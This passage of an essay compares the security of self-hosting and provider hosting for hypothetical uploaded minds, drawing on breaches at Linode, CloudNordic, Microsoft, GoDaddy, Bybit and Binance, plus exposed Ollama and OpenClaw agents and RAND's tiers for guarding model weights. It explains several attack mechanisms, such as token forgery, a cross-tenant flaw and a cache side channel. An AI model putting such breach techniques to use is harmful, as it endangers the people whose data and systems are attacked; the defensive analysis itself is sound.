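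According to SiliconANGLE (2012), the thief entered eight customers' accounts, all of which had some reference to bitcoin, and took about 46,700 bitcoins, then worth roughly $229,000. *Linode attack enables theft of 220k so far* lists 43,554 from the trading site Bitcoinica, 3,094 from a group that mined bitcoins together, and five from a site that gave coins away to attract new users.

If Linode had hosted minds, a thief with the same access could have searched the customer list for a particular person, or for anyone whose skills were worth stealing. Complete control of a mind's machine would have let the thief copy, edit or erase the mind's saved state. The restart would have been easy to notice, since the mind would have stopped and come back without the password to its own machine. But a thief who only wanted a copy might not have needed a restart, because many management systems can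 copy a running machine's disk.

After another breach in 2013, Linode found that its database contained some customers' console passwords in readable form and cancelled those passwords, according to its *Security incident update* (2013). In January 2016, it reset every customer's password while it investigated break-ins to three accounts, according to its *Security investigation retrospective*.

### CloudNordic's lost backups

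At four in the morning on 18 August 2023, ransomware shut down every system at the Danish hosting company CloudNordic and its sister company AzeroCloud. Data Center Dynamics' *Danish hosting firms lose all customer data in ransomware attack* cites Danish press reports that the attack hit hundreds of businesses. CERT-EU's *Cyber Security Brief 23-09* (2023) identifies the ransomware as Faust.

CloudNordic was moving servers from one data centre to another when it was attacked, and some of them were already infected, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hosting provider CloudNordic loses customer data in ransomware attack* (2023). The company explained that the move had connected these servers to the internal network it used to manage all the others. The attackers could reach both the primary and secondary backups, and they encrypted these along with every server's disks, as TechRadar's *Cloud hosting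 company customers lose all their data following ransomware attack* reports.

CloudNordic refused to pay the ransom and could not restore the data, so most of its customers lost everything they had stored with it. In a notice translated in BornCity's *CloudNordic*, the company told customers that the loss affected everyone it had not yet contacted. The director of both companies told a radio station that he didn't expect to have any customers left.

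A mind whose only backups were at CloudNordic would have been lost too, though perhaps not for good. Encrypted disks still hold the data, and someone who later obtained the attackers' key could restore it. The mind's relatives might reasonably want to keep the disks for decades in case someone does. CloudNordic also decided on behalf of all its customers not to pay the ransom. There are good reasons to refuse, since a ransom funds further attacks and the key may not work. But if the customers had been minds, a company director would have been deciding whether hundreds of people had a chance of running again.

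CloudNordic found no evidence that the attackers had copied any data, according to TechTarget, so any minds hosted there would probably not have been stolen.

The DeadBolt ransomware hit many more home storage boxes than CloudNordic had customers, but even its largest wave missed most of the QNAP boxes visible on the internet. The CloudNordic breach spared few of the company's customers. The relative risk of self-hosting and using a provider also depends on how often a host suffers a breach like CloudNordic's. Most hosts evidently go for years without one, but reliable figures are hard to find.

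### The signing key stolen from Microsoft

When someone logs in to a Microsoft mail account, Microsoft's identity system issues a token, a digital pass that identifies the user. The system signs the token with a secret key, and the mail servers accept tokens with a valid signature. Anyone who has the key can therefore forge a token for any user the key covers, without knowing the user's password.

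In May 2023 a group of spies that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 had such a key. Investigators link the group to the Chinese government. The fullest account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the US government had set up to investigate serious computer break-ins.

The key dated from 2016 and should have been retired. It should also have opened only consumer accounts, such as Hotmail. Microsoft had replaced its consumer keys by hand, but it stopped replacing them altogether in 2021 after the manual process was linked to a large outage. It had no alarm to tell staff how old a key was. Microsoft had also begun to publish its consumer and business keys in a single list without properly updating its token-checking software to tell them apart, so business mail servers accepted tokens signed with a consumer key. The board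 concluded that the group could have entered essentially any Exchange Online account in the world.

The spies used this power to read mail at only 22 organisations and in 503 personal accounts connected with them. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The spies downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. They had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks.

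Analysts at the State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the breach on 15 June. They were able to because the department had paid for a subscription with more detailed logs and had written its own alarm for unusual access to mailboxes. Microsoft at first suspected stolen passwords or infected devices, and took ten days to work out that someone was forging tokens. In late June it disabled the key used to forge them.

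Few if any of the other victims had the detailed logs, and Microsoft could not supply them because it had never collected them. Microsoft first told the Commerce Department that the intruders had entered on 21 June, but they had been there since at least 6 June. Some people mistook Microsoft's warnings for spam. Congressman Don Bacon changed his password after receiving an email advising him to, but changing a password doesn't keep out intruders who can forge tokens.

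Microsoft investigated 46 theories about the theft of the key. When the board finished its review nine months later, the company still did not know how or when it had happened. In September 2023 Microsoft had announced that the key was probably stolen from a file saved when a program crashed. It soon realised it had no evidence that the key had ever been in such a file, but did not correct the announcement until March 2024, after repeated questions from the board.

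The board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It based this partly on a comparison with other large providers, which had protections that Microsoft lacked. Google keeps a record of many of the tokens it issues, so it can reject tokens it never issued. Amazon uses separate keys for each user, and Oracle for each customer, so a thief with one stolen key could not enter every account. Joyce (2024), a member of the board, writes in *Cyber Safety Review Board* that Microsoft has since made a significant effort to improve.

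Storm-0558 used this key to open mailboxes, but a provider of hosted minds could use a similar key to sign orders to its management system. If Storm-0558 had stolen such a key, it could have copied any of the provider's minds without the originals feeling anything. The 60,000 emails contained only what State Department staff had written or received, whereas a copy of an ambassador's mind would contain everything the ambassador remembered, and the spies could question it for as long as they liked.

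Most people would have been in little danger, since the group targeted a few hundred accounts at a company with more than a billion customers. But anyone a foreign state wanted to spy on could not have kept the group out by being careful. The State Department's precautions helped it detect the intrusion but did not prevent it.

### A flaw that could have opened almost every account

Entra ID checks logins for organisations that use Microsoft's cloud. It keeps each organisation's users and settings in a separate area called a tenant. In July 2025 Dirk-jan Mollema, a Dutch security researcher, found a way to cross from one tenant into almost any other. *One Token to rule them all* (Mollema, 2025) explains how it worked.

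Some Microsoft services use a token called an Actor token to act on a user's behalf. The service puts this token inside a second token that names the user and the tenant. The second token has no signature, so anyone with an Actor token can write one. An old interface for managing Entra ID failed to check that the Actor token came from the tenant named in the second token.

Mollema got an Actor token in his own test tenant, changed the tenant number in the outer token, and could then read data in other tenants to which he had legitimate access. An attacker would also have needed the ID number of one user in the target tenant. Microsoft assigned these numbers in sequence, so a program could have guessed one within minutes or hours. The attacker could then have posed as that user to look up the administrators, then as one of them to take over the tenant. An administrator can access an organisation's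 mail, its documents and any machines it rents from Microsoft.

Reading data through the old interface left no record in the victim's logs. Organisations often invite each other's staff as guests, and a guest's entry contained the number needed to attack the guest's home tenant. Mollema estimates that an attacker could have moved from tenant to tenant and, within minutes, gathered enough information to compromise most tenants worldwide. Microsoft's separate clouds for particular countries were probably exceptions, but he could not test them.

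Mollema reported the flaw on 14 July, and Microsoft had fixed it for all its customers by 17 July. Microsoft found no sign in its internal records that anyone had abused it. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because the tokens left few traces and outsiders cannot examine those records. The Stack describes Microsoft's September notice about the flaw as bare-bones. SecurityWeek points out that, in the notice, Microsoft told customers they needed to do nothing and gave little idea of how serious the flaw had been.

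The quick repair is a strong argument for managed hosting. Every customer had the fix within three days, whether or not they had heard of the problem, while many owners of Exchange servers took weeks to install an emergency patch in 2021.

If a spy had found the flaw before Mollema did, any mind on a machine rented from Microsoft could have been at risk. The spy would first have had to grant themselves rights over the machine. That would probably have left a record, but under the name of the customer's real administrator. If this administrator was a relative or guardian, the mind might have wrongly blamed them for the theft.

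### Sharing a processor with strangers

A program called the hypervisor separates the virtual machines on a physical computer so that customers cannot read each other's memory. *From Hypervisor to Container* (2026), a survey of cloud security, describes attacks that bypass this separation as a particular concern for customers who rent infrastructure. An owner who runs one mind on a dedicated computer at home doesn't have this problem.

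Some of these attacks exploit a technique processors use to save time. A processor often runs instructions before determining whether they are needed, then discards the results if they are not. The discarded work still leaves traces in the cache, a small store of recently used data inside the processor. Another program on the same processor can sometimes work out what is in the cache by timing its own requests for data.

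In *Rain*, Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues tested such an attack on Google's and Amazon's public clouds. They used a flaw in older Intel processors, known since 2018, that lets a virtual machine read the cache of the processor core it runs on (a core is one of the processor's working units). Both companies had tried to prevent this by clearing the cache between customers and never running two customers on one core at once. But the hypervisor still used the same cores. The researchers found hypervisor code that they could make briefly load almost any data from the computer's memory into the cache, and they used a second program to read the data before it disappeared.

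On Google's cloud, the attack took an average of 15 hours to steal a web server's secret key from another virtual machine, and the researchers needed no prior knowledge of the victim. On Amazon's cloud, it reached only non-sensitive data belonging to Amazon's own software, because Amazon keeps customers' sensitive memory out of the hypervisor's reach. Neither company detected anything, although *L1TF Reloaded*, the report the researchers sent to both companies, mentions that versions of the attack had been running on the two clouds for weeks (Hertogh, Raymakers and colleagues, 2025).

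Google and Amazon had agreed to the tests. The researchers attacked only their own virtual machines, on physical computers they had rented for their sole use, so no other customer was at risk. Both companies have since installed a fix. Google also paid the team more than $150,000, the largest reward its cloud security programme had ever given.

This attack is too slow to steal a whole mind. It read about one byte per second, and on Google's cloud roughly half of the bytes were wrong at that speed, so the program had to keep checking its results. At one byte per second, copying 1.3 petabytes, the lower of the two rough estimates for a human brain, would take about 41 million years. But the web server's key was only 256 bytes long, and a key to a mind's encrypted backups could be even shorter.

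A customer can also take the simple precaution of renting a whole physical computer, as the researchers did, so that no other customer shares it. A mind that needed over a petabyte of memory would fill many computers anyway, though it might still keep its backup keys or login page on a smaller machine shared with other customers.

### People who work for the provider

Providers need some employees who can get into customers' accounts, because customers forget their passwords and damage their own systems. A dishonest member of Linode's support staff could have done much of what the thief did.

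Employees with access to users' private data have taken bribes. In 2022 a US jury convicted a former Twitter manager of acting as an agent of Saudi Arabia. He had accepted a luxury watch and large payments, and had looked up private information about users who criticised the Saudi government. Twitter did not host customers' machines, but its users had to trust its staff in much the same way as a cloud provider's customers do. A copy of a skilled or well-informed mind would be worth far more to a buyer than account details, so the bribes could be larger.

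Microsoft considered whether an employee had stolen the key that Storm-0558 used. It found no evidence of this and thought it unlikely, but could not rule it out without knowing how the theft had happened. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended that providers log every access to customers' business data, including their own, keep the logs for at least six months, and let customers see them at no extra cost. Such a log would make it riskier for a bribed engineer to copy a mind, as long as the engineer could not alter the log, but it would not prevent the copying.

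An owner who keeps a mind at home can choose the one or two people who have access to it, while a provider's customer has to trust many strangers, though the provider may screen and supervise them. At GoDaddy, one of the world's largest website hosting companies, intruders stole the logins of 199 employees who managed customers' websites. Each login gave the intruders another way in, though nobody has accused the employees of dishonesty.

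### GoDaddy's missing inventory

GoDaddy, a hosting company with about five million customers, advertised "award-winning security". In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused it of misleading customers about its security. The FTC's *GoDaddy Complaint* describes how the company managed its shared hosting service, in which many customers' websites share a server and GoDaddy maintains most of the software. The typical customer was a small business. The complaint is unusually detailed, but GoDaddy settled, so no court tested the allegations.

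According to the FTC, GoDaddy did not have a complete inventory of its machines. In September 2020 its main inventory covered about 15,000 devices, and when staff completed it over the following months, they found about 450,000. In autumn 2019, some 30,000 servers in the shared hosting service ran operating systems that no longer received patches, and the company had no plan to address this. It left patching to individual product teams and could not check centrally whether they had done it. Until 2020, employees could log in to manage customers' servers with only a user name and password.

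The FTC describes three major breaches.

| Discovered | What the intruders did | How GoDaddy found out |
|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Stole about 28,000 customers' logins and 199 employees' logins | Its home page went down, and it hired a security firm to investigate |
| November 2021 | Requested data on 1.2 million customers, which could include passwords and encryption keys | Customers complained |
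| December 2022 | Stole customers' logins again and sent some visitors to other sites | Customers complained |

The first intruder had been inside GoDaddy's systems for about six months before anyone noticed, and had replaced a file on about 45,000 servers with a malicious version. GoDaddy had no software to detect changes to its files. It believes the same intruder was behind the third breach, and returned through a malicious file that the company had failed to remove after the first.

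The first break-in probably began on a server that a customer maintained. GoDaddy also rented out servers that customers patched themselves, and it had linked these to its shared hosting service. The intruder seems to have exploited a missing patch on one of them and then moved across the link into shared hosting. Customers who had paid GoDaddy to do the maintenance were therefore at risk from customers who failed to patch their own servers. A mind on a managed service could be at risk in the same way if its provider also rented machines to people who neglected them.

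If these servers had run minds, the replaced files would have been the worst part, because the intruder could have altered thousands of people and left them running. Six months of backups would have contained the alteration too. In two of the three breaches, customers noticed the problem before GoDaddy did because their websites were malfunctioning, but altered minds might not have reported anything wrong.

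The FTC's settlement with GoDaddy became final on 21 May 2025, according to Parker Poe's *Federal Trade Commission Finalizes Order With Web Hosting Company* (2025). The FTC says GoDaddy must set up a full security programme and hire an independent assessor to review it, and may not misrepresent its security. In its complaint, the FTC argues that customers could not have protected themselves, because they had no detailed information about GoDaddy's security and the company had told them it was good.

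### How much depends on the host

GoDaddy's customers might have been unlucky in their choice of host. *Herding Vulnerable Cats* (Tajalizadehkhoob, van Goethem and colleagues, 2017) compared 1,259 shared hosting companies to separate the host's part in keeping websites secure from the customers' part.

The researchers scanned 442,684 websites in 2016 for 15 signs of care or neglect, such as outdated software. They used factor analysis to sort the signs into four groups whose members tended to occur together. The hosting company accounted for 27% of the variation between websites in basic server software, and 20% in a group that included publishing programs such as WordPress and the control panels that customers use to manage their sites. It accounted for less than 8% in each of the other two groups, which mostly reflected how customers had built their websites. Hosts therefore have some influence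 over patching, even for programs that customers can often update themselves.

The next step was to count how many of each host's websites criminals had used for phishing (tricking visitors into giving away passwords) or for spreading malicious software. Bigger hosts had more of these websites, and size alone explained 71% of the variation. The four groups explained 19% of the remaining variation for phishing and 10% for malicious software.

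The largest effect came from publishing programs and control panels. A host in the best tenth on this measure would have about a quarter as many phishing sites as a host of the same size in the worst tenth. Customers' own care also mattered, and for malware it mattered more than the host's patching.

These results don't prove that patching prevented the abuse. Good hosts may attract careful customers, and the researchers did not check whether the abused websites had the neglected software. Some hosts also install security fixes without changing the version number, so their software looks older than it is. This may partly explain why about 70% of the web servers that revealed their version were out of date, compared with about 34% of the publishing programs. Hosts usually control the web server, so one would expect it to be better maintained. The researchers suggest that attackers target publishing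 programs more often, which gives people a stronger reason to update them.

If the websites had been minds, a phishing page added by an intruder would have been an alteration, and minds at the worst hosts might have been several times as likely to be altered as minds at the best. This fourfold gap is far smaller than the 144-fold spread in exposures that Cyentia found between cloud providers, but Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues accounted for the size of each host and some of the differences between customers. They still could not explain most of the variation that remained after accounting for size. A customer who picked a host by the same outside signs could also choose badly. A scan of GoDaddy's websites, for example, would not have shown that the company had lost track of most of its machines.

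## Bitcoin kept by its owners and by exchanges

Thousands of computers keep copies of a public ledger that records how many bitcoins belong to each address. Only someone with an address's private key, a very long, secret random number, can sign an order to move its coins. Owners can keep the key on a phone, a computer or a small offline device. They can also leave their coins with an exchange, a company that trades cryptocurrency (bitcoin and similar currencies) and holds the keys for its customers.

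Millions of people have chosen between keeping their bitcoin themselves and leaving it with an exchange, and bitcoin consists entirely of data. Thieves will rob anyone, because one person's coins are worth as much as another's, and victims rarely get anything back. Radar Digital's *Blockaid identifies US$ 287 million in stolen cryptocurrencies* summarises a study of 60 attacks in which thieves took $1.18 billion and victims recovered 0.8% of it. A backup of the key doesn't help once someone else has spent the coins, so in this respect bitcoin resembles a mind more than photographs on a storage box do.

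### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, thieves stole nearly $1.5 billion from Bybit, a large exchange. Almost all of it was in ether, the currency of the Ethereum network. Bybit kept these coins in a cold wallet, whose keys stay on devices with no internet connection. Several executives, each with a separate key, had to approve any transfer.

The thieves got the transfer approved without stealing the keys. Bybit's executives used a website run by another company, Safe, to prepare and check their transfers. The thieves had broken into a Safe developer's computer and used the developer's access to add code to the website. The code took effect only for Bybit. When the executives opened what looked like a routine transfer, the page showed the amount and address they expected but sent their devices a different order to sign, which gave the thieves control of the wallet. The devices displayed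 this order as a string of code that few people could have interpreted, and the executives signed it.

Bybit's staff realised something was wrong only after the coins were gone, according to the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*. The FBI blamed TraderTraitor, a unit of North Korea's foreign intelligence service. Bybit stayed open and borrowed from other exchanges to cover the shortfall, as Coinspeaker reports in *FBI Confirms North Korean Hackers Behind Record $1.5 Billion Bybit Theft*. Within about three days it had replaced the missing ether, so its customers lost nothing.

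A provider of hosted minds might likewise require three engineers to approve any order to copy a mind. If all three read the order on the same web page, a thief could deceive them all by altering that page.

### Binance in October 2026

Binance, the world's largest exchange, lost about four times as much on 29 October 2026. *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026) summarises the company's account. In September, attackers posing as recruiters contacted a Binance software engineer. At the second interview they told the engineer to download an assignment, which contained malicious code that Binance's security software missed. By 20 October the attackers were spreading from the engineer's computer to two others. On 29 October they reached the tools that control Binance's wallets and began using its internal signing service to send coins to themselves.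 They took $6.34 billion, most of it in about 20 minutes.

Binance's *Security Incident Update* (2026), published within hours of the theft, found no evidence that any private key had leaked. As at Bybit, the attackers had obtained valid signatures from a system that still held its keys safely. Binance also lost time during the attack because it had to devise a procedure for revoking the stolen access.

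The company had stopped 57 other North Korean attempts that year, according to Greig. Few households could have stopped that many, though few would have been targeted so often. The FBI again blamed TraderTraitor. North Korea denied involvement, and President Trump said the United States was not yet certain who was responsible.

Binance and its partners froze about $2.85 billion of the stolen funds. They could do this because much of the money was in stablecoins, tokens that track the dollar and that their issuers can block. The first freezes came within an hour, according to *The $6.4 Billion Binance Exploit* (2026) by Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency. The company points out that nobody can freeze bitcoin or ether in this way.

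Binance promised to cover the whole loss. By 1 November it had used its own money to replace 95% of the stolen tokens, and customers could withdraw bitcoin again, according to The Straits Times' *Binance resumes bitcoin, ether withdrawals after covering bulk of stolen US$6.3 billion* (2026).

### Twelve years of waiting at Mt. Gox

The Tokyo exchange Mt. Gox once handled most of the world's bitcoin trading. In February 2014 it stopped withdrawals and then filed for bankruptcy, announcing that about 850,000 bitcoins were missing. It soon found 200,000 of them in an old wallet. Thieves had been stealing from the exchange undetected since 2011.

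Mt. Gox customers received their first bitcoin from the bankruptcy in 2024, and by March 2025 more than 19,500 had received some, according to EconoTimes' *Mt. Gox Pushes Creditor Repayment Deadline to Oct. 31, 2027*. Others are still waiting. A court has now extended the repayment deadline for the fourth time, and the bankruptcy estate still holds about 34,387 bitcoins, according to Nygaard's *Mt. Gox Repayment Timeline* (2026).

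Customers got back only a fraction of their coins, but the price had risen around a hundredfold since 2014, so many received more money than they had lost. They would have had far more if they had kept the coins themselves and not lost them.

Bybit and Binance could repay their customers quickly because their losses were small relative to their wealth, unlike Mt. Gox's. An exchange's ability to repay is therefore a poor measure of how well it guards its keys.

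An exchange may also take its customers' money itself. In 2023 a US jury convicted Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the exchange FTX, of fraud for spending billions of dollars of customers' money. Self-custody, or keeping one's own keys, would have prevented losses of this kind, but counts of hacking thefts leave them out.

### Thefts from owners

Chainalysis counted 158,000 thefts from personal wallets (the programs or devices that hold people's keys) in 2025, affecting at least 80,000 people. The thieves took $713 million, according to The Block's *Crypto hacks hit $3.4 billion in 2025, attacks on individual wallets rise*. That averages about $4,500 per theft and at most about $8,900 per victim. The number of thefts had roughly tripled since 2022 (Fortune, 2025), but the total stolen fell by half from $1.5 billion in 2024, so thieves seem to be taking smaller amounts from more people.

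A thief usually infects the owner's computer or tricks the owner into giving away the key or approving a transfer. According to DL News, these thefts have grown partly because more people hold cryptocurrency and their holdings are worth more. Exchanges and other companies have also improved their security, which may make individuals look like easier targets.

The true number of thefts from personal wallets is probably higher than these figures show, because such thefts are underreported and Chainalysis had to develop new methods to find them. The figures also cover all cryptocurrencies, not just Bitcoin. Bitcoin owners are less likely to be targeted than owners of other coins, according to BeInCrypto (2025), but their average loss has grown, which suggests that thieves are choosing richer victims. There is no full-year count for 2026 yet.

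### Lost keys

An owner who loses the only copy of a key loses the coins for good, because no company can reset it. James Howells, a Welsh computer engineer, accidentally threw away a hard drive in 2013 that held the key to about 8,000 bitcoins. He spent more than a decade trying to get permission to dig up the landfill.

Around 2020, Chainalysis estimated that about a fifth of all existing bitcoin was in wallets that seemed to be lost. The estimate relies on coins that have not moved for years, which look the same as coins that an owner has chosen to hold. Many of the lost coins date from bitcoin's early years, when they were worth almost nothing and people had little reason to look after them. Even if the true figure is half as large, owners have lost at least twice as much bitcoin this way as went missing from Mt. Gox.

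An exchange protects customers from this danger by letting those who forget a password prove their identity and get back in. But thieves can use the same process by pretending to be the customer. A self-hosted mind that encrypted its backups and lost the key would be like Howells, except that it would discover the problem only when it needed the backup, and might not be running by then.

### Owners attacked in person

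Some criminals threaten or torture owners until they hand over their coins. People in the industry call these wrench attacks, after a joke that a cheap wrench defeats the best encryption. In January 2025, kidnappers in France cut off a finger of a co-founder of Ledger, which makes devices for storing keys offline.

The Block's *More than $30 million stolen in violent crypto attacks in 2026* (2026) reports that thieves took more than $30 million in violent attacks on cryptocurrency owners in the first half of 2026, compared with a record $58 million in all of 2025. These sums are small beside other thefts, but they leave out failed attacks and injuries. A Chainalysis analysis published by ccinfo.nl (2025) found that violent attacks tended to follow the price of bitcoin, which suggests that criminals strike when owners have the most to lose.

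France has become the centre of these attacks since criminals obtained records from its tax agency that helped them find cryptocurrency owners. Keeping a key offline does not protect its owner from an attacker in the same room. Someone running a mind on a home machine would face the same problem if the address became known to criminals, who could also steal the machine. An attacker can force an exchange's customers to log in too, but they are somewhat safer if the exchange limits or delays withdrawals.

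### Comparing exchanges and owners

TRM Labs, another company that traces cryptocurrency, counted nearly 150 attacks in 2025, according to The Straits Times. The losses were so large that most of the victims must have been exchanges and other trading platforms.

| In 2025 | Attacks counted by TRM Labs | Thefts from personal wallets |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | Nearly 150 | 158,000 |
| Total taken | $2.9 billion | $713 million |
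| Average per incident | About $19 million | About $4,500 |

The average for the large attacks is misleading because a few were far larger than the rest. Chainalysis found that three hacks made up 69% of losses in 2025 and that the largest was over 1,000 times the size of the median, according to Asia Times. Bybit alone lost about twice as much as all the personal wallets together. The Binance theft of 2026 was about nine times as large as the personal-wallet total for 2025.

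An owner can't tell from any of this which arrangement is safer, because exchanges may hold far more money than personal wallets, or far less. A fair comparison would need the share of people robbed, or of coins stolen, each year under each arrangement.

The share of owners robbed is uncertain because the number of people who hold their own keys is unknown. The ledger shows addresses, but one person can have hundreds, and many are empty. If 10 million people held their own keys, 80,000 victims in 2025 would be 0.8% of them, and if 100 million did, the rate would be 0.08%. Chainalysis has compared victims per 100,000 wallets on different networks, but this doesn't give the rate per person.

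Binance held about $162.8 billion for its customers, according to its 2025 annual report, so the thieves took roughly 3.9% of its holdings. This was one exchange in a disastrous year, and many exchanges lost nothing. Calculating an industry average would require the holdings of every exchange, including those that have closed, and reliable figures are not available for all of them.

The answer also depends on whether a theft counts when the company repays it. Binance has 335 million registered users, and if it keeps its promise, none of them will lose anything. If we count only the money that people never get back, exchanges that can afford to repay their customers look much safer than self-custody in 2025 and 2026. But the relevant measure for a mind is what thieves managed to reach, and by that measure exchanges look much worse, since a single campaign against one company's staff and systems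 took billions of dollars belonging to many people.

### Splitting control among several keys

Bitcoin's owners can set up a wallet so that the network accepts a transfer only if it is signed with several keys. In a common version, any two of three keys are enough. An owner might keep one at home, give one to a relative in another town, and leave one with a company that specialises in holding keys.

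A burglar who steals the key at home can't move the coins, because one signature is not enough. The owner can use the other two keys to send the coins to a new wallet, which makes the stolen key useless, and can do the same if the house burns down. If the company closes or turns dishonest, the owner and the relative can move the coins without it.

As a rough estimate, suppose that in a given year thieves have a 1% chance of stealing any one key, the owner has a 1% chance of losing it, and what happens to one key doesn't affect the others. The chance that thieves get at least two of the three keys is then 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%, compared with 1% for a single key. The owner's chance of losing at least two keys is also about 0.03%.

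| Keys needed for a transfer | Chance that thieves can take the coins | Chance that the owner loses access |
|---|---|---|
| The only key | 1% | 1% |
| Any one of three | 3% | 0.0001% |
| All three | 0.0001% | 3% |
| Any two of three | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Spare keys protect against loss but give thieves more places to look. Requiring every key protects against theft, but the owner loses the bitcoin if any one key is lost. Requiring two of three keys makes both loss and theft more than 30 times less likely.

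Requiring two of three keys to move bitcoin assumes that the keys fail separately, which they may not. If all three are on devices of the same model, one flaw in that model could expose them together. A kidnapper can force the owner to telephone a relative who holds one of the keys. If thieves take the only copy of one key and the owner then loses another, nobody can move the coins.

Bybit had split control of its cold wallet, but the people who held the keys all relied on the same website to see what they were signing. Thieves can also bypass the keys. The Liquid Network, which lets people trade tokens backed by bitcoin, divides control of that bitcoin among a group of companies. Chainalysis' *How The $320M Exploit of Liquid Network Went Down* (2026) explains that thieves took $320 million of it by exploiting a software bug that let them exchange worthless tokens for real bitcoin.

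### Where coins differ from minds

Bitcoins are interchangeable, so an exchange can replace stolen ones or spread a loss evenly across its customers. If Binance had been unable to cover the loss itself, it could have taken 3.9% from every account, which most customers could have absorbed. A provider of hosted minds that lost copies of 3.9% of them could not spread the loss, because it would fall entirely on particular people and money could not undo it.

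Bitcoin owners whose key has been copied can also protect their coins by moving them to an address with a new key before the thief acts. A copied mind can't be protected this way, because the stolen data is the person. Moving the original to another machine would leave the thief's copy intact.

Cold storage suits bitcoin because coins lose nothing by sitting untouched for years. The ledger records who owns them, and the owner needs the key only to spend them. A mind's backups could also sit in a vault, but the mind itself has to be on a working computer while it is awake, and it would need some connection to the outside world to talk to anyone. It would be more like the hot wallets that exchanges keep online for daily withdrawals, such as the one the Binance thieves emptied. Exchanges limit that risk by keeping only part of their coins online, but a mind can't run with most of itself in the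 vault.

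## AI models and agents on private machines and at the laboratories

An AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without its owner's permission, much as a thief could run a copied mind. Many people now run freely available models on their own machines, while companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep their best models on guarded servers. AI also helps both attackers and defenders find flaws in other machines on the internet.

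### Model servers open to anyone

Ollama is a free program for downloading and running language models. It normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, and it has no login of its own. If its owner opens it to the internet to use it from elsewhere, anyone who finds the address can use it too, unless the owner puts a login in front of it.

Counts of exposed Ollama servers vary widely. In September 2025, the security group Cisco Talos found 1,139 through Shodan, a search engine for connected devices. The blogger insecurestack repeated the search in April 2026 and found over 25,000, as reported in *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*. The increase was partly due to Shodan becoming better at recognising Ollama. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* describes a longer project with Censys that recorded every open server that appeared over 293 days. SC Media's *Internet-exposed Ollama AI servers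 widespread* gives the total as 175,000, with nearly a third in China. Some of these servers were probably online only briefly, and changing home IP addresses may have inflated the total, as they did with Mirai. In May 2026, ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerability in Ollama May Expose Over 300,000 Publicly Accessible Instances* warned of a flaw that could leak private data from a server's memory.

Because the methods differ, these figures don't show how fast the number grew, but they suggest that publicity about open servers has not made the problem go away. Owners also seem slow to update. The security company Malware Patrol checked 4,400 open servers and found about 7% running the latest version. A server one version behind may be missing nothing important, but the most common version in the sample was much older.

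Most models on these servers are free to download, so an intruder gains little by copying them. The owner usually loses computing time instead. However, SentinelLABS and Censys found that models on 48% of the servers could use tools to run programs or contact other services. An outsider may be able to do much more damage through one of these servers.

### Personal agents

OpenClaw, an AI agent that people install on their own machines and connect to their messages, became popular in January 2026. According to the blog HackingPassion, it reads email, manages a calendar, books restaurants and remembers earlier conversations. It can run any command on the computer and keeps its passwords in unencrypted files. An intruder who took over an agent could therefore read and change its memory and send messages in its owner's name. OpenClaw is perhaps the closest thing to a self-hosted mind among the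 software people run at home, whether or not it is a person.

Like Ollama, OpenClaw by default accepts connections only from the computer it runs on. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* notes that OpenClaw's instructions recommend a private, encrypted connection for remote access, but many owners put its control page on the open internet anyway. Censys counted these pages by searching for their titles. Cruz's *OpenClaw (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))* reports a separate count by Bitsight, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports one by SecurityScorecard, another security company. BestHub's *250k+ OpenClaw Instances Exposed Online* and fanweixiao's *OpenClaw Security Exposure Watchboard* describe a public website, called a watchboard, that later listed far more exposed instances.

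| Date in 2026 | Exposed OpenClaw agents | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | 21,639 | Censys |
| 27 January to 8 February | More than 30,000 | Cruz |
| Around 9 February | 40,214, at 28,663 addresses | Infosecurity Magazine |
| By April | 250,586 | BestHub |
| By June | 605,904 | fanweixiao |

The last two figures deserve less trust than the others. The watchboard's counting method is unclear, and the site could be listing agents that are no longer online. The article with the June figure promotes a company that sells a safer way to run agents.

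An exposed control page may still ask for a password. The researcher Jamieson O'Reilly found more than 1,800 exposed pages in an early search and examined some of them by hand. Eight of those had no login, and 47 had one that worked. The pages he examined were not a random sample, so the ratio may not hold for the hundreds of thousands found later.

Missing patches were more common. SecurityScorecard rated 63% of the agents it found as vulnerable. Penligent, which sells security testing, cites a slightly later SecurityScorecard count. In that count, outsiders could have taken control of about 15,200 of 42,900 addresses, or 35%. The two percentages probably differ because the first includes less serious weaknesses. SecurityScorecard also linked 549 of the agents to earlier break-ins, which could mean their owners had put them on machines or networks that were already compromised.

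The totals could have risen even if thousands of owners heeded the warnings and closed their control pages, as long as even more newcomers opened theirs. To find out whether owners ignored the warnings, someone would have to follow the same machines for months, as the Dutch researchers did with Mirai infections.

Not all these agents run in people's homes. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that SecurityScorecard found them heavily concentrated at cloud and hosting companies. Their owners had rented a machine but maintained the agent themselves. OpenClaw's developers chose a safe setting that its users turned off, whereas the manufacturers of the cameras that Mirai infected had left Telnet on. A mind that wanted to talk to people outside the house would also be tempted to turn off such a setting.

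### Five levels of attacker

The laboratories have much more to lose than most owners of an Ollama server. A leading model is very expensive to train, and anyone who stole its weights could run it without the developer's safeguards. In 2024 RAND, an American research institute, published *Securing AI Model Weights*. *Securing AI Model Weights* sorts attackers into five classes and describes a level of security meant to stop each one.

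| Security level | Attacker it should stop | Rough budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur working for a few days | $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional working for a few weeks | $10,000 |
| 3 | A criminal group or an insider | $1 million |
| 4 | A capable state's ordinary operation | $10 million |
| 5 | A leading state's top-priority operation | $1 billion |

RAND's advice includes keeping as few copies of the weights as possible, on closely watched systems that few employees can reach. RAND also recommends hiring testers to attack the systems and running a programme to guard against dishonest insiders. It thought that reaching level 5 would take years and require help from national security agencies.

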